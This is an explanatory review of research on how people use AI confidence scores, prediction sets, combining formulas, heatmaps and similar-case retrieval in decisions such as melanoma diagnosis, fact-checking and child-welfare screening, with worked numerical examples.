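| People decide everything, with the exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three scores (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o decides when confident, people decide the rest with the score | 74.9% |
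| GPT-4o decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |

The score clearly helped people who had to decide every statement. Exact scores brought no measurable improvement over three possible scores, even though the scale was familiar. Results were best when GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people its scores for those remaining statements made no significant difference.

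These participants also gave the AI too little influence, but unlike the radiologists, they did so because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's score would raise it by only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this idea.

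Shared evidence mattered less here than it did for the X-rays. People could look things up and GPT-4o could not, and their judgments were only weakly related to its own after accounting for whether the statement was true. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 100% than when it was 50%, although this barely reduced the quality of their own evidence.

The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that can search the web. It was correct 86.4% of the time on its own. If people decided every statement with its help and responded to its scores as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be correct 83.0% of the time. The best division of statements between people and the model would still give people about 14% of them, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7%.

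### Divide the cases or change the display?

Some researchers conclude that the person and the program should mostly work on different cases. In the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the radiologist, the program or both should diagnose each patient, given the program's score, the cost of a radiologist's time and the seriousness of missing a disease. If a miss does little harm, the program should decide almost every case. If it does great harm, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should work without the score.

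Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, and the physician Eric Topol make a similar case in an editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their proposals, which include sorting cases by complexity. A program might clear normal scans by itself and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. The program and the radiologist would handle some other cases together. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test such arrangements in pilot programmes first.

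Dividing the cases avoids the mistakes people make when they combine evidence, but it loses what a person might have added. If the fact-checking thresholds applied to the forearm case, the program would decide alone at 80%. The patient's remark that the mark had grown would not count, and nobody would notice that the score came from a pen mark. The division can still be right on average, because people may lose more by misusing scores than they gain by catching such errors. But this depends on the scores being calibrated for the clinic's patients.

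The other response is to change the display. In both experiments people saw only a number, so the radiologists couldn't have allowed for shared evidence. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases "unless these mistakes can be corrected". They calculate that far more cases would go to person and program together if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, but they didn't test whether training or a different display could bring radiologists closer to doing so.

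In the fact-checking task, a display that helped people weigh the same evidence better could add very little. A statistical method that combined the scores with people's answers as well as possible was correct 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% from dividing the statements. A display might still help people find new evidence, for example by showing which part of a statement to look up. Agarwal and colleagues note that little research has examined how explanations should deal with information that the person and the AI share.

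### A score from 1 to 20

In a Colorado county, teams of child-welfare screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Missing a case can leave a child in danger, and an unnecessary investigation can do lasting harm to a family. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with 19 of these screeners while the county was introducing a program that gives each report a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest).

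A team usually spends five to ten minutes on a report. It weighs facts that make abuse more likely, such as an adult's criminal record, against facts that make it less likely, such as a trusted adult in the child's life. The program calculates its score from 461 pieces of information, including the ages of the child and parents, past reports and court cases. The screeners know the ages too and have a written description of the alleged abuse.

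Suppose the description worries the team and the score is 4. The team can't tell from the score whether the program weighed the same facts differently or lacked the fact that worries them. The team also has to decide whether to investigate now, while the score predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. Zytek and colleagues identify unresolved disagreements and unclear predictions as common obstacles to using such models. After observing and interviewing the screeners, they concluded that the most promising addition was a list of the factors that had raised or lowered the score.

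People can sometimes notice that a bare score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers also used a score from 1 to 20, and for a time a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of them. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a miscalculated score, and they generally still sent cases for investigation when the score was too low.

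This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work with real consequences, although many of the errors were mild and they were not assigned at random. Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account and access to the county's records on the family. The most common fault made the program read some entries as zero, so a worker may have seen a low score beside a file that listed several earlier reports.

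## Does it help to give the number in another form?

Instead of "80% melanoma", the screen could show a graded warning, a plain yes or no, or a short list of possible diagnoses, still without giving reasons. The doctor could also enter their own opinion and let a formula combine it with the program's. None of these gets more information out of the program than its full set of probabilities, so they can help only if people or formulas use that information better.

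### Graded warnings

A graded warning replaces the probability with one of a few levels. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared graded and yes/no alarms on simulated images of passengers' bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item such as a knife. The yes/no alarm read "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The table shows the expected messages for 100 bags when the AI is right 90% of the time.

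| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Bags without one | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

The yes/no alarm would label 34 of these bags "Danger", and 79% of those 34 would contain an item. The graded alarm is more informative because it marks 16 bags as doubtful, which the screener could examine more closely.

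With this aid, people nevertheless did significantly worse when the alarm was graded than when it was yes/no. Their sensitivity (d′) with the graded alarm averaged 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. With aids that were right 70% or 80% of the time, the two alarms didn't differ significantly. Only 18 students supplied usable data, six at each level of reliability, so one or two unusual people could have produced this result. It does agree with the coloured-dot experiments, in which graded cues helped people no more than yes/no cues.

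### Deliberately coarser categories

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose deliberately removing detail from a score. This may help people who make mistakes when they combine evidence, though it could only hurt someone who combined it perfectly.

Suppose melanoma and mole are equally likely at first, and the doctor sees nothing in the mark that favors either. The doctor should then answer melanoma whenever a calibrated score is above 50%. A doctor who gives the program too little weight might answer melanoma only above 65%, and would be wrong about most of the marks that score between 50% and 65%. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the doctor can't tell these marks from the ones that score 90%. If 80% of the marks with that message are melanomas, the message is strong enough to persuade the doctor to answer melanoma for all of them.

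Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that, when the designer doesn't know what the person has seen, the best place to cut a scale into two parts is roughly the score at which someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. That score is 50% for someone deciding which category is more likely, and 10% for a doctor who removes any mark with more than a 10% chance of melanoma.

They tested the idea on 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who read simplified versions of real applications and approved the loans they expected borrowers to repay on time. Some participants had no AI, some saw its exact score, and others saw only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% cutoff gave the best results. People who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They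 also decided about 7% faster than people with the exact score. Simplicity alone can't explain the gain in accuracy, because the messages with the 30% and 70% cutoffs were just as simple.

The gain closed only 40% of the gap between people with the exact score and an ideal decision-maker, leaving about 6 percentage points. The participants had no useful information beyond what the AI's score reflected, so an ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI. The experiment shows that a coarse message can make people follow an AI more often when it is more accurate than they are, but it couldn't measure how much the message worsens decisions by people who have useful information the AI lacks.

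A doctor who is told only that the score is "above 50%" could miss information they need. Suppose they learn something, independent of the score, that is ten times as common with moles as with melanomas. The combined probability of melanoma is then 11% if the score is 55%, and 91% if the score is 99%. The doctor should answer mole in the first case and melanoma in the second, but can't tell which case it is from "above 50%". However, in the fact-checking experiment, where people did have something to add, coarser scores worked about as well as exact ones.

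### How a program makes a list of candidates

When there are more than two categories, the program can list every plausible label. This list is called a prediction set, and conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long it should be. The developer chooses how often the list should contain the correct label (its coverage), and the method finds a cut-off that achieves this.

Suppose a version of the skin classifier distinguishes four conditions and its developer wants 90% coverage. The steps are:

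1. Collect calibration cases, which are photographs with known diagnoses that the developer did not use to train the program. Here there are 99.
2. Give each case an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the correct diagnosis. If it gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.70, the error score is 0.30.
3. Sort the 99 error scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
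4. For each new photograph, keep every label whose own error score would be no more than 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the program gives melanoma 0.55, mole 0.30, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) 0.10 and basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) 0.05, the list contains melanoma and mole.

The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, the error score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor program will need longer lists.

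The 90% is an average over cases and does not hold for each image. Suppose 900 of 1,000 marks are easy and 100 are unusual. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the easy marks and 45% of the unusual ones, coverage is exactly 90%, but the list for an unusual mark is more likely to miss the correct diagnosis than to include it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the average is mistaken for a statement about the individual case even in some published applications. No method can guarantee coverage for practically every image without making assumptions about the data.

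Hullman and colleagues also note that a list doesn't show which of its labels is more credible. The doctor sees "melanoma, mole" but not the numbers, 0.55 and 0.30. The same cut-off would be even worse for the original two-category program. It would keep both melanoma at 80% and mole at 20%, so the list would contain every possible answer.

### Do lists improve people's decisions?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, separated the benefit of seeing alternatives from that of seeing how uncertain the program is. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the program's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal lists, which varied in length. Both kinds of list contained the correct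 label about equally often.

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three fixed labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. For the comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. Much of the benefit came from cases where the conformal list had only one label, which people could take as a sign that the program was fairly sure. But the program's top answer alone was correct for 67.2% of the comments, and it was also more accurate than the people with lists at classifying names. Only the people naming objects did better than the program. None of the participants saw a probability, so the experiment can't show whether a list is better than a probability such as "80%".

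Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), with 600 people and a much harder task, in which each photograph had one of 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no prediction, the program's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal list without scores. Some photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which the program's calibration cases did not.

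When the altered photographs were easy for the program, the conformal lists gave the worst results of the three AI displays. People were correct 79.5% of the time with the lists, 85.7% with ten scored labels and 89.6% with one. The order was different for hard altered photographs. The table groups the hard photographs by the length of their conformal lists and shows how often each display contained the correct label.

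| Display | Lists of about 30: label shown | Lists of about 30: people correct | Lists of about 91: label shown | Lists of about 91: people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top label with score | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten labels with scores | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal list | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The conformal lists did best among the AI displays here, but they also contained the correct label far more often than the others, so the advantage may have little to do with how people read them. With the longest lists, people did no better than those with no AI. Those lists contained the correct label nine times in ten, but people chose it only about half the time. The lists usually included the correct label for these altered photographs, but the method doesn't guarantee this for images so unlike the ones used to calibrate it.

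These results are consistent with each other if lists help only when they are short. In the three tasks that Cresswell and colleagues used, the lists averaged about two labels. When they lengthened the lists for the online comments from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, although they didn't test whether this difference was reliable.

List length also affects who benefits. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that lists improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Giving every group the same coverage, which developers often do to make lists fair, widened the gap. For example, if a skin classifier were less accurate for patients with dark skin, it would need longer lists to reach the same coverage for them, and longer lists help the doctor less. The researchers recommend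 giving all groups lists of similar length instead.

### Making people choose from the list

Some designers go further and allow only the answers on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the program was right 85%. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also pick "Other" and give any label. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate at all useful coverage levels. The others correctly labeled some photographs when the right label was missing from the list, but they more often gave a wrong answer when it was there.

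*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that with a forced choice, people don't have to judge when to trust the list. The harm in the title happens when the correct label is missing from the list, so someone who would have been right alone must give a wrong answer. If melanoma were not on the list for the forearm, the doctor could not choose it, whatever the patient said about growth. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested lay people on everyday objects, with no case history to draw on.

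### Letting a formula do the weighing

A formula can also combine the two opinions, so that the person doesn't have to. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, do this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating a probability from several inputs. For the skin mark, the formula would be:

probability of melanoma = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁h + β₂m))

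Here *h* is the doctor's stated confidence, with a plus sign if they chose melanoma and a minus sign if they chose mole, and *m* is the same for the program. A computer finds the weights β₀, β₁ and β₂ that best fit past cases with known diagnoses. Fitting the weights together can allow for the average overlap between the doctor's and the program's judgments.

Suppose the formula's weights are 0, 0.6 and 2, and the doctor rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The program's 80% for melanoma makes *m* equal to 0.8. If the doctor answers "mole" with a confidence of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance of melanoma. With a confidence of 2 it gives 60%, and with a confidence of 3 it gives 45%, so the doctor's answer changes the classification only when their confidence is 3.

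Yáñez and colleagues applied the method to recorded answers from two experiments. In one, 171 neuroscientists tried to tell real study summaries from versions with altered results. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 did the same task more accurately, but adding a human's answer still improved every team of one or more models. When the researchers used only everyone's choices, without their confidence, the improvement was no longer reliable. In the other experiment, people and image classifiers identified objects in very noisy photographs. Adding a person again improved every team, but confidence made no difference.

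The method depends on people and machines making different errors, and confidence helps only if it reflects accuracy. The neuroscientists' confidence reflected their accuracy fairly well. They were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low and 82% when it was high. The researchers avoided the strongest models available because a person may have little to add to a much better machine. Today's models are much stronger than Llama 2, so the benefit may not be the same size with them.

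The form of an AI's number may affect how well people learn to state their own confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. In a practice phase, they saw the output of a program that was right 94% of the time, shown as categories, calibrated probabilities or overly cautious probabilities. Later, without the AI, only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. Their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. A score that describes the program correctly may therefore be a poor guide to how confident a beginner should be, since beginners should be less certain.

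With the formula, a calculation does the weighing instead of the doctor. If its result is final, the doctor only supplies an input. If the doctor still decides, they have to avoid counting their own opinion twice, because the 60% on the screen already includes it.

### The grounds of the score

Suppose the program gave a score of 80% because of violet ink beside the mark. A graded display would still show a high warning, and a coarse one would still read "above 50%". The ink could also determine which diagnoses appear on a list. The formula would give the score its usual weight, because the weights reflect the program's average reliability, whatever it responded to in this photograph. In any of these forms, the doctor would still not know what the score was based on.

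## Does it help to mark the parts of the image that drove the decision?

A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most affected the model's score. If violet ink had produced the 80% score for the forearm, a good heatmap would be brightest over the ink, and the doctor would have a reason to disregard the score. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanations for clinicians, found that 37 studies, or nearly three quarters, used heatmaps or similar displays.

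### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that most user studies have since tested. The method works on convolutional neural networks, classifiers that pass a photograph through a series of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer before. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record how strongly one pattern is present at each position in the photograph. One map might respond to jagged edges and another to violet patches, although nobody specifies which patterns the network learns, and many have no simple name.

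To make a heatmap for melanoma, Grad-CAM goes through these steps:

1. Take the raw score for melanoma, *a*, before the softmax turns it into a probability.
2. For every position in every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which *a* would change if the value there rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each feature map to get its weight. If a map had only four positions, with gradients of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its weight would be 0.5.
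4. At each position, multiply the value in each feature map by that map's weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, then stretch the grid over the photograph and colour it.

If A₁, A₂ and so on are the values at one position and α₁, α₂ and so on are the weights, then:

heatmap value = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + α₃A₃ + …)

The table works through an invented example with three feature maps and four positions on the forearm.

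| Position | Jagged edges (weight 0.5) | Violet (weight 1) | Even colour (weight −0.5) | Total | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the mark | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Centre of the mark | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Ink | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Clear skin | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The ink is twice as bright as the edge of the mark. The centre's uniform colour counted against melanoma, but the centre stays dark because the last step removes all negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a second map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients, which marks the regions that count against a category. A doctor who sees only the usual map doesn't see the program's evidence for a mole.

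The grid had only 14 × 14 positions in the tested networks. A heatmap that coarse can separate the ink from the mark, but it blurs fine details, such as tiny dots in the pigment, into their surroundings.

### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Suppose the heatmap is bright over the lower edge of the mark. The doctor knows that this region raised the melanoma score, but not whether the reason was the edge's shape, colour or contrast with the skin. If they had already noticed that the edge was jagged, the program may have counted the same thing or something else in the same place, so they can't tell how much evidence they share with it. The brightness is not a likelihood ratio either. The map is more useful if it marks a spot the doctor hasn't examined, because they can then go back and look.

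A heatmap can clearly mark an object even when the network gives that object a score of practically zero. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for people to notice, so that a network was more than 99.99% sure it showed an airliner. The heatmap for "cat" still marked the cat. A surgeon who tried heatmaps in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that they showed where the AI was looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". The surgeons in that study rated the heatmap lowest on average among the displays they tried.

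The melanoma heatmap also depends only on *a*, while the 80% depends on the difference between *a* and the mole score, *b*. A dark patch that raised both scores equally would be bright on the map but would not change the probability. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps that explain "why this class?" from those that explain "why this class and not that one?". The doctor needs the second kind, but an ordinary Grad-CAM map is the first kind.

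Different methods can mark different regions for the same decision. A simple alternative to Grad-CAM is to cover one patch of the photograph at a time and record how far the score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means that both rank the regions in the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. The other coarse-map methods they tested matched the patch-covering results less closely than Grad-CAM did. A doctor who switched methods could therefore see quite a different map.

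Heatmaps can also differ between networks. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, trained two networks on the same bird photographs, changing only the random settings they started from. Birdwatchers use two features to recognise the species in one of the photographs, and each network's heatmap marked a different feature. A network needs only one way of telling categories apart, so a dark region on a heatmap may still contain good evidence.

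### Soft highlights and hard boxes

Soft highlighting shows a classifier's confidence on the image itself by making each region more visible the more confident the classifier is that it contains what the person is looking for. The older approach, hard highlighting, draws a box around every region where the classifier's confidence is above a cutoff. Kneusel and Mozer (2016) compared the two in experiments with online participants in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*.

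In the most realistic experiments, people searched black-and-white satellite photographs for a McDonald's. A classifier calculated the probability that one was at each point. The soft display tinted likely areas red, more strongly where the probability was higher, and kept the photograph's light and dark detail. The hard display drew red boxes where the probability was above 50%, usually about six per photograph.

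Two experiments with 90 people each included photographs without a restaurant. In one, a buzzer sounded after each wrong click and people could try again. In the other, they gave a single answer, so the researchers could also calculate their sensitivity, d′.

| Display | Restaurants found, several tries | Restaurants found, one answer | d′, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 43.9% | 18% | 1.90 |
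| Hard boxes | 62.8% | 29% | 2.49 |
| Soft highlighting | 70.7% | 34% | 2.70 |

The classifier's own d′ was between 1.97 and 2.19, depending on the cutoff, so people with either kind of highlighting did better than the classifier or people alone. This is complementary performance, which few of the displays in earlier experiments achieved. The advantage of soft over hard highlighting is less certain, because the difference was only borderline significant when Kneusel and Mozer calculated d′ separately for each person.

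Soft highlighting has an advantage when the classifier is unsure, because a restaurant with a probability of 40% gets a faint tint but no box. In the experiment with several tries, people found more of these low-probability restaurants with soft highlighting than with boxes or no help. Boxes can also draw attention away from everything outside them. Kneusel and Mozer cite an earlier study in which marking the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing, though boxes had no such effect in their own experiment.

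Both kinds of highlighting led to more false alarms in photographs without a restaurant. With soft highlighting, people also took longer to decide that none was there, 11.3 seconds compared with 9.4 without help.

These results contrast with the experiments on coloured dots and baggage alarms, where graded ratings or warnings helped people no more than a yes or no. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that graded highlights work because human attention is good at combining what stands out with what a person is looking for. A tint guides the eyes without anyone having to work out what a rating of 2.14 means. However, the tasks differ too much to show that this explains the contrast.

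Soft highlighting might help a doctor search a photograph of a patient's whole back for one suspicious mark among fifty. It would add little on the forearm, where the doctor already knows which mark to examine. The tint represents a probability for each place, so it doesn't show what made a place suspicious. Kneusel and Mozer leave open whether experts would benefit as much as their participants, who were new to satellite images.

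### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers and related systems. Of these, 47 compared showing a heatmap with showing no explanation. Heatmaps improved performance in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and harmed it in 14. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't show how large the effects were.

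The task explained more of the variation than the method used to make the heatmap.

| What people had to do | Usual effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model relies on a misleading cue | Helped fairly consistently |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart, then do it without help | Helped |
| Predict how a model will answer when it confuses two similar categories | No help, sometimes harm |
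| Classify pictures of everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classify difficult images, including medical scans | Mostly no help, sometimes harm |

Müller's explanation is that heatmaps help when people need to know where something is, as they do when checking a model for misleading cues. People estimating someone's age from a photograph already know to look at the face, and the hard part is judging age from features such as wrinkles. In one reviewed experiment on this task, distorted heatmaps worked as well as normal ones, which suggests that neither helped much.

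Heatmaps mostly helped people judge the AI when its answer was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when its answer was right. In one medical study, heatmaps helped doctors recognise disease but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. The doctor looking at the forearm is judging the image, so a heatmap would be most likely to help when the program is correct.

Several studies found that heatmaps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one, people agreed more with the AI's uncertain answers and less with its confident ones, the opposite of what they should have done. The closest comparison to adding a heatmap to "80% melanoma" comes from studies that added one to a confidence score. The heatmap helped in some, made no difference in others and occasionally did harm.

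The review contains much less evidence on who benefits. Only one study compared people with different levels of expertise in the subject, testing radiologists looking for fractures with different heatmap designs. The more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Those with less experience did better with ordinary heat colours than with a scheme that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present or absent. Most of the 68 studies tested lay people, and only about half reported statistical tests.

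### Heatmaps in clinical studies since 2025

Newer studies with health professionals have also had mixed results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and radiography students on X-rays of arms and hands. They judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one. After judging all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

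On examinations that showed an injury or disease, participants' accuracy was 66% without help, fell to 58% with the heatmap and rose to 72% after they saw the AI's verdict. The researchers had deliberately used an AI that performed poorly on these patients, classifying only 12 of the 21 examinations correctly. Each participant saw only three examinations, and many used a phone. Participants also saw the heatmap before the verdict, so they did not yet know whether a bright patch on a wrist was the AI's reason for diagnosing an injury or for ruling one out.

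The review of explanations for clinicians describes a better comparison, in which 35 neurosurgeons made diagnoses with and without an AI. They were correct 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Almost all the improvement came from the prediction, and the heatmap added no reliable benefit. Of the decisions people changed because of the explanation, 31% got worse.

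*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But by the second reading they had already seen every image, and the study made no comparison with the AI's prediction alone. In the small expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), accuracy was 75% with explanations that named the features the model had recognised and 81.7% with heatmaps as well, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

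### Can a heatmap expose a bad reason?

The main argument for heatmaps is that they reveal when a model relies on the wrong thing. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, using photographs from an image search. Its heatmaps were bright over faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the classifier had learned to use gender. When they added female doctors and male nurses to the training photographs, keeping the total the same, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

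They were acting as developers, who could examine many heatmaps and retrain the model. Someone deciding a single case can use the same warning sign. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* reports telling radiologists that a program's prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edge of the tumour. A doctor could similarly doubt a prediction about a skin mark if the heatmap is brightest over violet ink. The map wouldn't show what the score would have been without the ink, so someone would still have to crop the photograph and run the program again.

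A heatmap may not reveal a mistake, because a model can rely on the right part of the image and still be wrong. A program that mistakes a mole for a melanoma often does so because of the mole itself, so the heatmap is bright over the mole, as it would be for a correct answer. Müller describes experiments in which a model often confused two similar species of fox. Heatmaps didn't help people learn which species it would choose, probably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers.

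This limits what a doctor can learn. Suppose the program classifies 1,000 skin marks and gets 200 wrong. The heatmap is brightest outside the mark for 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| Brightest part of the heatmap | Program right | Program wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the mark | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| On the mark | 760 | 140 | 16% |

A heatmap can give the doctor a good reason to doubt the program but only a weak reason to trust it. Before seeing a heatmap, the doctor should expect the program to be wrong 20% of the time. A map that highlights the wrong part of the image raises that to 60%, while one that highlights the right part lowers it only to 16%. Of the program's 200 errors, 140 come with a map that highlights the right part.

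According to Müller, when a heatmap marks an informative area, people tend to infer that the AI is correct. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that heatmaps that match a clinician's intuition can create misplaced trust in a fragile model.

### When does a heatmap seem to fit?

To use a heatmap as a warning sign, people also have to notice when it is in the wrong place. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied how 90 people make this judgment. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with an outlined object and nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map, drawn with different display settings. They selected every version they thought captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because people mostly agree about the obvious cases.

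People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spread beyond the object, but only 2.41 when it covered just part of the object. For a skin mark, this could mean that a doctor accepts a broad bright patch that covers the mark and the ink beside it, even if the ink produced most of the score. The doctor might also think a small patch on one edge of the mark is a mistake, even if that edge is the most informative part.

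The way a designer draws the map can also change how reasonable the same model output looks. When maps covered too much, people accepted an average of 4.24 versions drawn with contour lines and 3.90 drawn in graded colours, but only 2.63 drawn as a plain mask that shows or hides each region. Zhao and colleagues think people used the gradations to discount the fainter areas. The researchers asked only whether the maps fitted the objects, so their results don't show how often such judgments lead to wrong decisions.

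### How experts explain what they see

Pazzani and colleagues argue that heatmaps are the wrong way to explain images to users, because experts don't explain images this way. In years of reading bird guides and medical journals, they found heatmaps only in articles about AI. A birdwatcher they interviewed circled parts of a bird in a photograph and described each one, for example the thick legs that separate a vireo from a warbler. The birdwatcher also named the species most easily confused with this one and explained how it differed. A heatmap can mark the same parts but leaves out the descriptions and comparisons.

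In a survey, 21 expert birdwatchers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they would recommend each kind of explanation for identifying a bird. The median rating was 6.5 for labelled arrows and 2 for Grad-CAM heatmaps. An experiment with 336 students then tested whether the explanations helped beginners learn to distinguish similar species. For the experiment, the researchers drew the heatmaps by hand so that they marked exactly the right features. Students who saw these heatmaps learned no faster than students who were told only the correct species, while students who saw labelled arrows learned faster than both groups.

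This conflicts with Müller's finding that heatmaps help people learn categories, although some of the studies behind that finding also chose the teaching examples carefully. The experiment shows that marking the right place may not be enough for a beginner, who may look at the bird's head without knowing what to notice there.

Labelled arrows may not show what a network used if they come from an expert's knowledge of birds. Pazzani and colleagues would show users both features that distinguish the species in their example, even though each network used only one. This doesn't faithfully explain either network's answer, though it may be the best way to teach someone to recognise the bird. A doctor who wants to know whether the jagged outline already counted towards the 80% has to know what the program used.

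## Does it help to show similar or contrasting cases?

Experts often explain what they see by comparing it with something similar, as the birdwatcher did by naming the species most easily confused with the one in the photograph. A display can allow the same kind of comparison by showing photographs of past patients, with their confirmed diagnoses, beside the photograph of the forearm. Developers call this content-based image retrieval because the program searches by appearance rather than by captions.

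### How a program finds similar cases

The search reuses a network that has learned to classify photographs. Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, describe the usual steps for skin marks:

1. Train a classifier on photographs with known diagnoses.
2. Run every photograph in an archive through it, but stop before it produces any scores. Averaging each feature map in the last layer gives one number per pattern. Their network produces a list of 1,792 numbers for each photograph.
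3. Make the same kind of list for the new photograph and compare it with every stored list.
4. Show the closest photographs with their diagnoses.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists A and B it is:

similarity = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₃B₃ + …) / (length of A × length of B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. When no number is negative, the result ranges from 0, for photographs with no patterns in common, to 1, for photographs with the same patterns in the same proportions. The table uses invented lists of only three numbers each.

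| Photograph | Jagged edges | Dark pigment | Violet | Similarity to the forearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mark on the forearm | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Past melanoma with a little ink | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Past mole with a lot of ink | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
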